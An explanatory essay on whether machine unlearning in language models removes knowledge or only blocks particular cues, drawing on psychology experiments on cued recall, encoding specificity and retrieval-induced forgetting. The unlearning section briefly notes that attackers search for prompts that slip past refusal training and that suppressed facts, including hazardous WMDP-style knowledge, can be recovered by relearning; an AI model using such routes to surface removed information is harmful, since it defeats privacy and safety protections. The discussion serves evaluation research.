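# Does suppressing one retrieval route remove knowledge or only block a cue?

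## Stored knowledge and the cues that retrieve it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen part of its training data. With language models, the programs behind chatbots, engineers usually do this by training the model further, using that material, until it stops producing it. The model then fails to answer questions it could answer before, either because the information is gone or because it is still stored but those questions no longer retrieve it.

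Psychologists have dealt with the same ambiguity in human forgetting since the 1960s. They separate *availability*, whether information is still stored, from *accessibility*, whether a person can recall it with a given cue. A *retrieval cue* is anything presented during recall that may bring back a stored item, such as a word, a question, or a context.

### One fact and the ways of asking for it

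In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) on short statements about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, so no model could have learned this fact anywhere else. A researcher can ask about it in several ways to find out whether a model has learned it.

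| Route | Cue | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | What did Daphne Barrington direct? | "A Journey Through Time" |
| Reverse | Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? | Daphne Barrington |
| Reworded | Ever heard of Daphne Barrington? They're the person who… | a continuation that gives the title |
| Translated | ¿Qué obra dirigió Daphne Barrington? | the title |
| Multiple choice | Which of these four works did Daphne Barrington direct? | one letter |
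| Related facts | In which city did the work that Daphne Barrington directed open? | the city, if the model has learned that too |

Each row is a *retrieval route*, a way of reaching the fact through a particular cue and form of answer. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) uses the term "access path" and includes deliberate extraction attacks. The last row differs because, barring a lucky guess, a model can answer it correctly only by using the Barrington fact as a step, without ever stating it. A person who can answer the first row can normally answer the second, but we can't assume the same of a language model.

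### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, determine the result. The weights contain no entry for Daphne Barrington that an engineer could look up and delete.

Training sets the weights by prediction. The training program shows the model a text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and computes a loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, the average loss under weights $w$ is

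$$\ell = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} -\log P_w(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

The loss is near zero when the model gave the right tokens a probability close to 1, and large when it gave them a low probability. *Gradient descent* then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough passes over the Barrington sentence, the model gives the title a high probability when it follows the words "Daphne Barrington is the director of". To begin with, this is all we mean by "the model has learned the fact".

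When Barrington's name comes before the work's title in a sentence, training improves the model's prediction of the title from the name, but not of the name from the title. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that an update may change the model's internal representation of Barrington to include information about the work, without changing its representation of the work to include information about Barrington. If so, the forward and reverse questions can depend on different stored material, which makes the instruction to "delete the fact" ambiguous.

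### Why anyone wants facts removed

Privacy law is one reason people want to remove knowledge from models. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA, which give people a right to have their data deleted. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) takes as its typical case a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have chatbots answer questions about them. Copyright is another reason, and authors have sued OpenAI and Meta. A third is that some knowledge is dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks, along with a method for making models fail them.

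Blocking one cue could be enough for some of these motives and close to useless for others. A music publisher may be content once a model stops printing the lyrics. But a person whose address is in the weights has reason to worry about any question a stranger might think of, and a stranger who wants weapons information will search for a question that retrieves it.

### Unlearning, step by step

The engineer first divides the training data into a *forget set*, which the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which it should keep. For Barrington, the forget set could be the original sentence and its thirty paraphrases in the training data. Real requests rarely specify the forget set this clearly. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who wants a song removed may not know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates in a trillion-token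 corpus the model learned it from. When they picked the forget set by searching for matching text, unlearning often suppressed the song or book only weakly.

In principle, engineers could discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. This new model, called the *reference model*, is the standard for comparison because it was never trained on the forget set. But training it takes as much compute as the original training, so engineers adjust the existing model instead, using methods that differ in the quantity they minimise.

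*Gradient ascent* runs training backwards on the forget set. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The objective is the average log-probability of the unwanted answers,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

and minimising it drives those probabilities towards zero. The trouble is that the logarithm has no floor. Zhang and colleagues show that an example the model has already unlearned goes on pushing the weights about as hard as before, so the model keeps drifting until it is useless, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Maini and colleagues print a specimen: asked about the future plans of a fictional author, a model after two passes of a gradient-ascent variant replied with a phrase that ended in "running running running". Adding the ordinary training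 loss on the retain set helps, though it does not cure the problem.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) was Zhang and colleagues' repair. It borrows from a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse one. With $\pi_0$ for the model before unlearning and $\beta$ for a positive constant, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

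This loss cannot fall below zero. For each example, its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_0^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once an answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, so training barely lowers that answer's probability any further.

Both formulas contain only prompts and answers from the forget set. If that set contains only the question "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" and its answer, training meets its objective once the model is unlikely to give that answer to that prompt. Neither formula includes the reverse question or the same question in Spanish. Whether the model also stops answering those questions correctly depends on how it stores the fact, which the objective does not specify.

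*Representation misdirection* (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, leaves the outputs alone and works on the *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network hands to the next. Let $M(t)$ be the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, $\mathbf{u}$ a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ a scale. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\|^2,$$

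with an average over the tokens of each text. The first term replaces the activations on hazardous text with a large meaningless signal that later layers struggle to process; the second, weighted by $\alpha$, holds activations on harmless text where they were. The forget set here consists of research papers and code, and the WMDP questions play no part in the training. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model of the time, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while a general knowledge test slipped only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Neighbouring subjects fared worse: the model also lost introductory virology. And since the method changes only three layers, Li and colleagues themselves concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

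### Two neighbours: editing and refusal

*Model editing* changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for one chosen fact. For example, an editor would try to make the model attribute a different work to Barrington, and the edit would succeed if the model gave the new title. Unlearning does not supply a replacement title. Maini and colleagues also distinguish the two by purpose, since editing research aims to understand and manipulate models rather than protect privacy. Editing is still relevant to retrieval routes because Berglund and colleagues point to earlier work in which an editing technique changed an association in one direction but not the other.

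*Refusal training* teaches the model to decline. In the TOFU version, engineers replace the answer to each forget-set question with one of a hundred variants of "I don't know", then train normally on those pairs and the retain set. This adds a response, but the training objective has no term that would weaken anything else the model associates with Barrington, and people who want the answer can look for a prompt that doesn't trigger the refusal. Li and colleagues prefer unlearning for this reason, since an attacker who gets past the refusals should then find that the knowledge is gone. The dispute is over whether unlearning methods achieve this or only install a subtler refusal.

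### How researchers score forgetting

The usual test is TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for the field. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 nonexistent authors, covering details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, whose pairs form the forget set. Because the authors are fictional, the experimenters control every exposure the model has had to the facts. They can also produce a reference model easily by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set.

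For each question in the forget set they compute a *truth ratio*:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean over wrong answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, used because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording it trained on. The exponents correct for length. For a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase is that her primary literary genre is Historical Fiction, and a wrong answer replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance". If the model gives the wrong answers an average score of 0.1 and the paraphrase a score of 0.5, $R$ is 0.2. A model with no information gives right and wrong answers similar scores, so $R$ is near 1.

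The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the unlearned model's distribution of truth ratios with the reference model's. For each model, it plots the share of questions with a truth ratio below every possible value, then measures the widest vertical gap $D$ between the two curves. $D$ and the number of questions determine the p-value, which is small when the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. A large p-value counts as success here, because it means the test detected no significant difference between the unlearned model and one that never saw the authors.

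The passing threshold is a convention. Maini and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues refer to the customary 0.05. Lizzo and Heck require p above 0.1, which is a little stricter, and call that the TOFU criterion. By the test's formula, with 300 questions per model, $D$ must stay under about 0.10 to pass at 0.1. With the 40 questions of the two-author task, a $D$ of 0.27 still passes.

Too much suppression also fails. A model that assigns the true answer a far lower probability than the reference model does is just as easy to tell apart from it, and under gradient ascent the score rises to a peak and then falls as training continues. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that stronger suppression need not mean better removal. A broken model that produces gibberish can pass, however, because it assigns right and wrong answers equally low probabilities.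 TOFU therefore adds a second score, model utility, which combines nine measures of performance on the retained authors, real authors and world facts.

Lizzo and Heck report both scores for the twenty-author task in English on Llama 3. Gradient ascent failed the test even though it reduced utility from 0.62 to zero. NPO reached p = 0.029, short of the 0.05 needed to pass, and reduced utility to 0.23. Their own method, UNLEARN, finds the directions in the weights that carry the forget set and projects them out. It passed clearly, with p = 0.257 and utility at 0.60. Zhang and colleagues had got NPO past 0.05 on the same task with an older Llama model and an added retain term, so rankings of methods depend a good deal on the set-up. A pass by any method covers only the questions in the test.

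### Three things that may have happened

If a model has gone through one of these procedures and no longer answers the forward question about Daphne Barrington, the fact may be gone. In that case, every retrieval route works as badly as it does in the reference model, and reteaching the fact takes about as long as teaching it to the reference model.

Alternatively, the model may have held several copies of the knowledge and lost one. Lizzo and Heck have some direct evidence for this, though "copy" is a loose term when knowledge is stored in a network of weights. They split what a multilingual model had learned about the TOFU authors into a part shared by all the languages and a smaller part specific to each. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while removing one language's specific part mainly affected that language. They acknowledge that knowledge from a model's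 original training may be arranged differently, because the facts they tested were fictional and learned through fine-tuning.

The remaining possibility is that the fact is intact but a learned response keeps the model from stating it. Unlearning objectives allow this because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model can therefore make "The author's full name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" very unlikely just by making the opening words "The author's full name is" unlikely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a TOFU result that fits this account. The researchers applied unlearning until the models no longer produced the target authors' full names, then trained them briefly on questions of the same form about other authors. The models began producing forgotten names that were not in the new training material, so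 they must still have held those names in some form.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) has a similar scale, from suppressed behaviour through weakened representation to true forgetting. Its middle step differs from a lost copy, because a weakened representation should make every retrieval route somewhat worse, whereas a lost copy should disable some routes and leave others unaffected.

It is harder to tell whether unlearning removed one of several stored copies of a fact or only blocked access to a fact that is still stored. Either could leave a model that answers in Spanish but not in English, so counting right and wrong answers can't distinguish them. That requires examining the model's internals or measuring how quickly a little further training restores the English answer. Some failures may also predate unlearning. If a model only ever saw Barrington's name before the title,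 it may never have been able to name Barrington when given the title, in which case its failure to do so after unlearning doesn't show that anything was removed or blocked.

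## How cues control what people recall

In the early 1960s, psychologists had two common explanations for why people can't repeat all of a long list of familiar words they have just heard. The memory of a word might decay within moments, or later words might push it out. Both explanations imply that the missing words are no longer stored. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone, at the University of Toronto, suspected that many of the words were still stored but that people could not find them.

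### Recall with and without category names

In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) tested 948 high-school students in their classrooms and analysed the 929 complete records. Each class heard a recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words. Each category's name came before its words, and the students knew they did not have to remember the name. One list began with four-footed animals (cow, rat) and weapons (bomb, cannon).

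The students then received recall booklets, without having known which kind of test to expect. Half of each class got numbered blank lines, and the other half got the category names with space beside them for the words.

Students who had the category names recalled more words from all nine lists, although the difference was not statistically significant on the 12-word list with four words per category. The advantage was larger for longer lists and smaller when each category had more words. It was largest on the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without them, a gain of 19.8 words, or 126%.

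On the lists with several words per category, students who recalled anything from a category recalled 2.32 words from it on average, whether or not they were given the category names. So the names helped only by leading students to categories they would otherwise have missed entirely.

Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing explained little of the gain, although a student who sees "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering it from the tape. They used the 24-word list with four words per category, which had the smallest of the significant differences. Students with the names wrote 17.7 words, of which 15.1 were right, and students without them wrote 14.6, of which 13.4 were right, so the names prompted 3.1 extra responses. In published norms, which record the words people give when they hear a category name, the average word on this list had a probability of 0.052. At that rate,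 3.1 guesses yield 0.16 correct words, compared with an actual difference of 1.7.

Everyone then took a second test with the category names. Students who had already used the names scored about the same as before (21.20 words on average, against 21.17), so a second attempt alone did not improve recall. Students who had started with blank lines now recalled significantly more than on their first attempt, again except on the 12-word list with four words per category. But they did not catch up on any of the nine lists with the classmates who had used the names from the start. Tulving and Pearlstone did not try to explain this shortfall, because the two groups had taken different first tests and they could no longer assume that both had the same words in storage.

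### Why the change has to come at the test

That caution follows from the experiment's logic. Both halves of a class heard the same words under the same instructions until they opened their booklets, so on average they must have stored the same amount. If the experimenters had told half the students beforehand that category names would be on the test, those students might have paid more attention to the categories and stored more words. A higher score would then not have been evidence about retrieval.

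A little algebra makes the point exact. Let $s$ be the share of the list that students have in storage when the test begins, and $r_c$ the share of those stored words that a cue $c$ retrieves. Leaving guesses aside, the share they recall is

$$R_c = s \cdot r_c .$$

We can't separate the two factors from a single score. A student who recalls a third of the list may have stored a third and found all of it, or stored everything and found a third. With two scores that share the same $s$, we can put limits on both factors. On the list of 48 categories, $R$ was about 0.74 with the category names and 0.33 without them. Since $r_c$ cannot exceed 1, $s$ was at least about 0.74, so the students without names found at most 0.33/0.74, or about 44%, of the words they had stored.

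Cued recall gives only a lower bound on what is available in memory. Recalling a word with a cue shows that the word was available, but failing with every cue tried so far doesn't show that it is gone, because a better cue might exist. Tulving and Pearlstone thought it quite possible that more powerful cues would have raised recall further, though they also accepted that some words might really have decayed. They claimed that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible.

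Earlier researchers had compared different kinds of test and found that people recognise more words than they can recall unaided. This comparison is harder to interpret because a recognition test supplies the word, and judging whether it was on the list may take less stored information than producing it. The same caution applies when a language model fails the open question about what Daphne Barrington directed but picks the right title out of four, because a fragment of the fact could be enough to pick the title.

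Language models are easier to test than students in one respect. An auditor can test the same weights with both the English and the Spanish question, because asking one does not change them, whereas a first recall test may well change what a student remembers on the next.

### Strong cues that fail

"Weapons" may help people recall "bomb" because they associated the two words long before the experiment. Donald Thomson and Tulving called this idea the associative continuity hypothesis. Tulving, however, had argued in a 1968 paper with Shirley Osler that a cue works only if the person stored its relation to the word at the same time as the word. Thomson (1984) admits in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he designed his experiments to show that Tulving, then his supervisor, was being foolish.

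Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, gave 180 first-year students a list of 24 words to study, for three seconds each. The experimenters chose a strong cue and a weak cue for each word from free-association norms, which record the first word people give in response to another. For BLACK, the strong cue was "white" and the weak cue was "train". On average, 42% of people respond to a strong cue with the target word, and 1% to a weak cue. Students studied the words alone, with the weak cues or with the strong cues, and the cues at the test also varied between groups. The mean numbers of words they recalled in Experiment I were as follows.

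| At study | No cues at test | Weak cues at test | Strong cues at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| With weak cues | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| With strong cues | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

A weak cue such as "train" helped only students who had studied it beside BLACK, who recalled 15.7 words with the cue and 10.7 without one. This fits Tulving's view, but it is also to be expected of a cue with almost no prior association to the word. The two hypotheses make different predictions for students who studied train–BLACK and then saw "white". If the old association is enough, they should recall about 19 words, as many as students who had studied BLACK alone. If a cue must have been stored with the word, "white" should help no more than a blank line, and they should recall 10.7. They recalled 13.9 words, which is between the two predictions.

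Thomson and Tulving could explain this result without giving up their hypothesis. Some students may have ignored "train" and studied BLACK as if it stood alone, in which case "white" would help them as it helped the students who had studied BLACK alone. But Experiment I could not show whether students had done this, and the hypothesis might equally have been wrong.

Experiment II therefore gave students a reason to use the weak cues. Two lists in a row had the same weak cues at study and at test, and students recalled 18.3 words on average. On a later list, the test had strong cues instead, without warning. Recall fell to 5.4 words in one group and 5.5 in another, not significantly different from the 7.1 words recalled by a group that had no cues. The strong cues did help students who had been studying words alone. When these students got them just as unexpectedly, their recall rose from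 11.0 words to more than 16.

Confusion over the sudden switch might have caused the collapse, so Experiment III mixed weak and strong cues from the beginning and labelled the new cues as new. Students recalled 73% of the words whose weak cue stayed the same and 33% of those whose weak cue was replaced by a strong one, which rules out much of the confusion explanation. But Experiment III had no uncued condition, so the conclusion that strong cues gave no help depends on a comparison with the other two experiments, where uncued recall after study with weak cues ranged from 30% to 45%. Thomson and Tulving also had no explanation for the result of the reverse switch, from strong cues to weak, after which students recalled 3% of the words. They conceded that this asymmetry fit the rival hypothesis better.

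The figure of 5.5 words is suspiciously low. Going by the 42% in the norms, someone who had never seen the list would get about ten of the 24 words right by writing down the first word that came to mind for each strong cue. Some students must have thought of "black" when they saw "white" and decided against writing it down. Philip Higham based a 2002 critique on this possibility. He ran a similar experiment in which some people could leave blanks and others had to answer every cue. When people had to answer, switching the cues no longer made a difference. Higham concluded that the switch had affected people's judgement of which words belonged to the list, and their willingness to report them, but not retrieval.

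Zeelenberg (2005), in *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory*, replied that the original design, which Higham had followed, was confounded. In three experiments with a different design, the cues present at study affected recall even when people had to answer every time. So retrieval does suffer, but the size of the 1970 collapse in recall probably reflects both answers people withheld and answers they could not retrieve. The collapse has also not always replicated. Leo Postman reported in 1975 that strong cues absent from the study list helped people recall words they had studied with weak cues. The evidence that recall of a word depends on what accompanied it at study is much stronger than the evidence that a strong cue gives no help at all when the word was studied with a different cue.

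### Failing to recognise what one can recall

Tulving and Thomson turned the hypothesis into a general principle, *encoding specificity*, in 1973. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, quote the formulation: the specific operations people perform on what they perceive determine what they store, and "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective" in reaching it. A cue works to the extent that its information was part of how the person stored the item.

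The experiment that accompanied the formulation had four phases. People studied pairs such as whisky–WATER, in which the first word led them to think of water as a drink. They then saw a new cue, "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind, often including "water". Next they circled any of their own words that they recognised from the study list. Finally they saw "whisky" and tried to recall its partner. They recalled 63% of the words in this last phase, but had recognised only 24% of the list words that they had written down.

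Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had already found a milder version of the effect under stricter conditions. Sixteen students practised 48 pairs such as tooth–ache and air–port until they could supply the second word of every pair twice in a row without a mistake. Tulving then gave them a sheet of 96 words and unlimited time to tick the 48 second words they had just learned. On average, they missed 4.6 of these and ticked fewer than one wrong word. Tulving points out that recall can't be higher than recognition if the cues are identical, but it can be when the recall test includes "tooth" and the recognition test does not.

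People failed to recognise about one in ten of the words they could produce on demand, even though a copy of the answer would seem to be the strongest possible cue. The effect varied widely between words. In the 1973 data, people recognised QUEEN and BUG more than half of the time and never recognised WATER or COLD. Later work found almost no such failures with unique names such as Kierkegaard, which have only one meaning to encode. This matters for any comparison with facts about people, because the answers are often unique names.

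### Is the principle circular?

A standard objection to encoding specificity is that it can explain any result after the fact. If a cue retrieves a word, the person is assumed to have encoded the word with it, and if the cue fails, they are assumed not to have. Encoding can't be observed, so no result could count against the principle. Thomson and Tulving's own reasoning is open to this objection. When "white" helped students who had studied BLACK alone, they inferred that those students had thought of "white" themselves. When it also helped, a little, students who had studied train–BLACK, they inferred that some of them had ignored "train".

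The best reply is that an experimenter can set up the encoding instead of inferring it. The experimenter knows before the test whether a student saw "train" beside BLACK. From that alone, the principle predicts which students "train" will help later, and the prediction could have failed. The review *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* (2017) describes a limit to this reply, which is the difference between a nominal and a functional match. Showing someone the same word twice guarantees a nominal match, but the second showing may not correspond to anything in the memory trace, which is what the principle is about.

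Hannon and Craik tried to measure the match between study and cue independently. They had 20 judges rate how similar a word's sense was in two different pairs, then ran the four-phase experiment with 60 other people. Some studied WOMAN with a similar word ("milkmaid") and others with a contrasting one ("groom"), and the later cue was also either similar ("female") or contrasting ("man"). They predicted good recognition when the two relations matched and poor recognition when they did not. Recognition was 46% and 53% in the matching conditions. It fell to 32% in one mismatched condition, as predicted, but was 46% in the other, the same as in one of the matching conditions. Hannon and Craik concluded that something besides the match affected recognition, possibly how richly people had elaborated the word when they studied it. This partial failure is the best answer to the charge of circularity,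 because a circular principle could not have failed. It also shows that the match alone does not predict recall.

Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argues that the match between a cue and what was encoded tends to go together with recall but doesn't cause it. On this view, a good cue singles out its target. The instruction "recall a word from the list", for example, is a poor cue for any particular word because it matches every word on the list equally. Badham, Poirier and colleagues (2016), in *Aging and Memory as Discrimination*, infer that a closer match may help only if it makes the cue better at distinguishing the target from its competitors.

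According to the related *cue-overload principle*, which Olga and Michael Watkins put forward in the 1970s, a cue becomes less effective as the number of items under it grows. An advantage of this idea is that an experimenter can count those items in advance. Gardiner (1983), in *Tests of the generality of the cue-overload principle*, uses it to explain why category names are such useful cues. Each name covers a few words, while "the list" covers them all. But the principle gives no exact relation between load and recall, and it did not hold in Gardiner's experiments when the words varied in how typical they were of their categories.

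Even so, changing what accompanies an item at study changes which cues retrieve it later. A 2024 study, *Variation in encoding context benefits item recognition*, still counts encoding specificity among the robust and replicable properties of memory for events. Researchers can test the strict version, that no cue can work without prior encoding, only if they measure the encoding separately.

### Words lost to later learning

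In the experiments so far, students forgot words that no one had tried to make them forget. Unlearning works through further training, so its closest human parallel in this early work is *retroactive inhibition*, in which learning new material lowers recall of older material. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists regarded it as the main cause of forgetting, but they disagreed about whether the new material destroys the memory of the old or interferes with recalling it.

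In 1971, Tulving and Joseph Psotka had people learn several lists of categorised words in succession. The more lists people learned after a given one, the fewer words they could freely recall from it. The decline alone is ambiguous, because the groups had done different things between study and test and might no longer have had the same words in storage. But when Tulving and Psotka supplied the category names, people recalled most of the lost words. In the paper's title, they described the effect as "inaccessibility of information available in the memory store".

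Cue overload is one possible explanation for how later lists interfere with recall of earlier ones. A person trying to recall everything must use a general cue to reach the categories, and each additional list ties more categories to that cue, making it less effective. When the person is given a category's name, they no longer need the general cue to reach that category. Two of Gardiner's experiments on retroactive inhibition supported this explanation.

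Cues can also reduce recall. In *Recall as a self-limiting process*, Roediger gave people only some of the category names from a list. They recalled more items from those categories than people without cues did, but fewer from the others, and this loss grew with the number of names given. A tester who prompts for some items can therefore make others look forgotten.

Researchers continued to disagree about whether retrieval failure fully explains retroactive inhibition. *A Markov model for measuring storage loss and retrieval failure* (Bäuml, 1996) describes analyses that use people's recall of related pairs, such as apple–pear, to estimate the probability that they have stored a pair as a unit and the probability that they can retrieve a stored unit. With additional lists, the probability of retrieval fell, but some analyses also found a fall in storage. Storage loss here means only that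 the pair is no longer stored as a unit, and the person may still be able to recall each word separately. Something similar could happen to a fact in a language model. The model might still produce "Daphne Barrington" and "A Journey Through Time" in other contexts but have lost the connection between them, which is what matters for this fact.

### Choosing cues for a test of forgetting

Suppose an unlearned model no longer answers "What did Daphne Barrington direct?". $R_c$ has fallen to about zero for one cue, which is consistent with any value of $s$ from zero to one. More failures on similar questions add little evidence if those questions all depend on the same route. A single success is much stronger evidence, provided the tester has allowed for guessing, as Tulving and Pearlstone did. For a language model, the reference model's score is the natural baseline for guessing.

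Thomson and Tulving's results also bear on which questions to try. Testers tend to use the most direct question or the cue closest in meaning, such as "white" for BLACK. But when people had studied BLACK with the weak cue "train", "train" worked best, and a tester would be unlikely to think of it without seeing the study list. For a language model, the closest equivalent of the study list is the training documents that contained the fact, and the person who asks for its removal often doesn't know which documents those were. If the fact appeared in many different contexts, a wide range of cues may retrieve it.

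The comparison is limited because students who failed to recall BLACK still knew the word and its meaning. They had forgotten only that it was on a particular list, whereas unlearning is usually meant to remove a fact wherever the model learned it. The way transformers, the networks behind current language models, look things up determines whether a model's recall depends on a similar match between the question and what it has stored.

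The category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment were limited as cues because students had heard them with the words during study. A purer test would use an *independent probe*, a cue that played no part in the learning or in whatever caused the forgetting. Encoding specificity makes such a probe hard to find and its failures hard to interpret, because a cue that was absent during learning may fail for that reason alone.

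## Testing whether forgetting belongs to the cue or to the memory

To interpret a failure to recall a word from an unfamiliar cue, an experimenter needs a baseline of other words that people learned in the same way. The experimenter tests these words with equally unfamiliar cues but otherwise leaves them alone. In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork published a procedure that includes such a baseline. They found that recalling some words makes people forget related ones, an effect known as *retrieval-induced forgetting*.

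### Forgetting caused by remembering

People first study pairs of a category and one of its members, such as fruit–orange, fruit–banana and drinks–rum. Then they practise recalling half of the words from half of the categories. They practise each word several times, using prompts such as "fruit–or___" for orange. After a delay spent on an unrelated task, they try to recall everything they studied.

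By then there are three types of word. People have practiced orange (labeled Rp+ in research papers) and some other fruits, but not banana (Rp−). Rum (Nrp) is a baseline word because people practiced nothing from its category. People saw banana and rum equally often, and experimenters rotate which categories people practice, so if people recall banana less often than rum, the practice on other fruits is the likely cause.

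In *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014) repeated the 1994 experiment with students and with people recruited online. The students studied 16 categories of six words plus two filler categories, and the online participants studied four categories.

| Type of word | Example | Recall, 72 students | Recall, 140 people online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | orange | 79% | 63% |
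| Unpractised, from a practised category | banana | 41% | 42% |
| From an unpractised category (baseline) | rum | 45% | 50% |

Recall of words like banana was four percentage points below the baseline among the students and eight points below it online, and both differences were statistically significant. Each student had 24 such words to recall, so four points is about one word.

Some of this forgetting may arise during the final test. Rowland and colleagues showed people the category names and let them write down the words in any order. People tend to begin with the words they have practised, which can make the others harder to recall. An experimenter can prevent this by asking for banana with "fruit–b___" before asking for orange. Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval*, pooled 512 samples of people from 143 papers. Where they could compare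 percentages, the forgetting averaged 10.9 points when people chose the order and 4.5 when the experimenter controlled it.

### Blocking or inhibition

According to the *blocking* explanation, the forgetting arises at the test. Practice has strengthened the link between "fruit" and orange, so when people see "fruit" again, orange comes to mind and interferes with recalling banana. The memory of banana is unchanged. Blocking resembles cue overload, except that it depends on the strength of the competing words rather than their number.

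Anderson and his colleagues favour *inhibition*, which happens earlier, during practice. In their account, the prompt "fruit–or___" brings banana to mind as well as orange. People suppress banana to settle on orange, and the suppression outlasts the practice. Storm and Levy (2012), in *A progress report on the inhibitory account of retrieval-induced forgetting*, argue that "inhibition" should mean a mechanism whose function is to make an item less accessible, not just a score below the baseline. They accept that blocking happens too, since without competition there would be nothing to inhibit. The dispute is over whether blocking is enough to explain the forgetting.

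In the earlier formula, $R_c = s \cdot r_c$, blocking lowers $r_c$ for the cue "fruit", while inhibition lowers it for every cue. Neither requires $s$, the share in storage, to change, so banana may still be in storage even if the inhibition account is right.

Some evidence bears on this question without any change of cue. Murayama and colleagues measured forgetting in standard deviations of the recall scores, and it averaged 0.35 across all samples. In 17 samples, people reread pairs like fruit–orange instead of recalling orange. Rereading also strengthens orange, so if blocking caused the forgetting, people should have forgotten words like banana, but the average effect was only 0.07 and not significant. In 11 other samples, people were given impossible prompts such as "fruit–wo___", which fits no fruit. They still forgot words like banana (0.28), although they had not strengthened any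 competitor by recalling it.

Other results are less favourable to inhibition. When people saw orange and had to complete "fr___", they had no reason to suppress other fruits, yet the forgetting effect averaged 0.37 across seven such samples, with clear forgetting in some and none in others. An argument for inhibition based on correlations has also weakened. If blocking were the cause, one might expect the most forgetting where practice had strengthened its targets most, and Murayama and colleagues found no such relation once experimenters controlled the order of recall. But as the Psychonomic Society's *Is iron stronger than copper?* recounts, Jeroen Raaijmakers simulated recall with an established model of competition between memories and found that the model did not predict the correlation.

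### A cue that took no part in the practice

Anderson and Spellman (1995), in *On the status of inhibitory mechanisms in cognition*, proposed a more direct test, which cues the forgotten word with an *independent probe*, such as "monkey" for banana. Practising fruit–orange has not strengthened any link between monkey and orange, so if blocking is the whole explanation, people should recall banana from "monkey" as well as they would have without the practice. If they have inhibited the memory of banana itself, recall should suffer with "monkey" as it does with "fruit".

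Let $D_c$ be the forgetting that shows up with cue $c$, meaning recall of the baseline words minus recall of the competitors, each with a cue of the same kind:

$$D_c = R_c^{\text{baseline}} - R_c^{\text{competitor}}.$$

Blocking alone gives $D_{\text{same}} > 0$ and $D_{\text{independent}} = 0$. Inhibition makes both positive. If both processes occur, $D_{\text{same}}$ should be larger. The baseline words get independent probes too, so if a probe is weak because it was absent at study, it lowers both of the scores being compared, and the effect should largely cancel out of the difference. But if a probe is so weak that people recall almost nothing with it, $D_{\text{independent}}$ will be near zero whatever happened to the memory.

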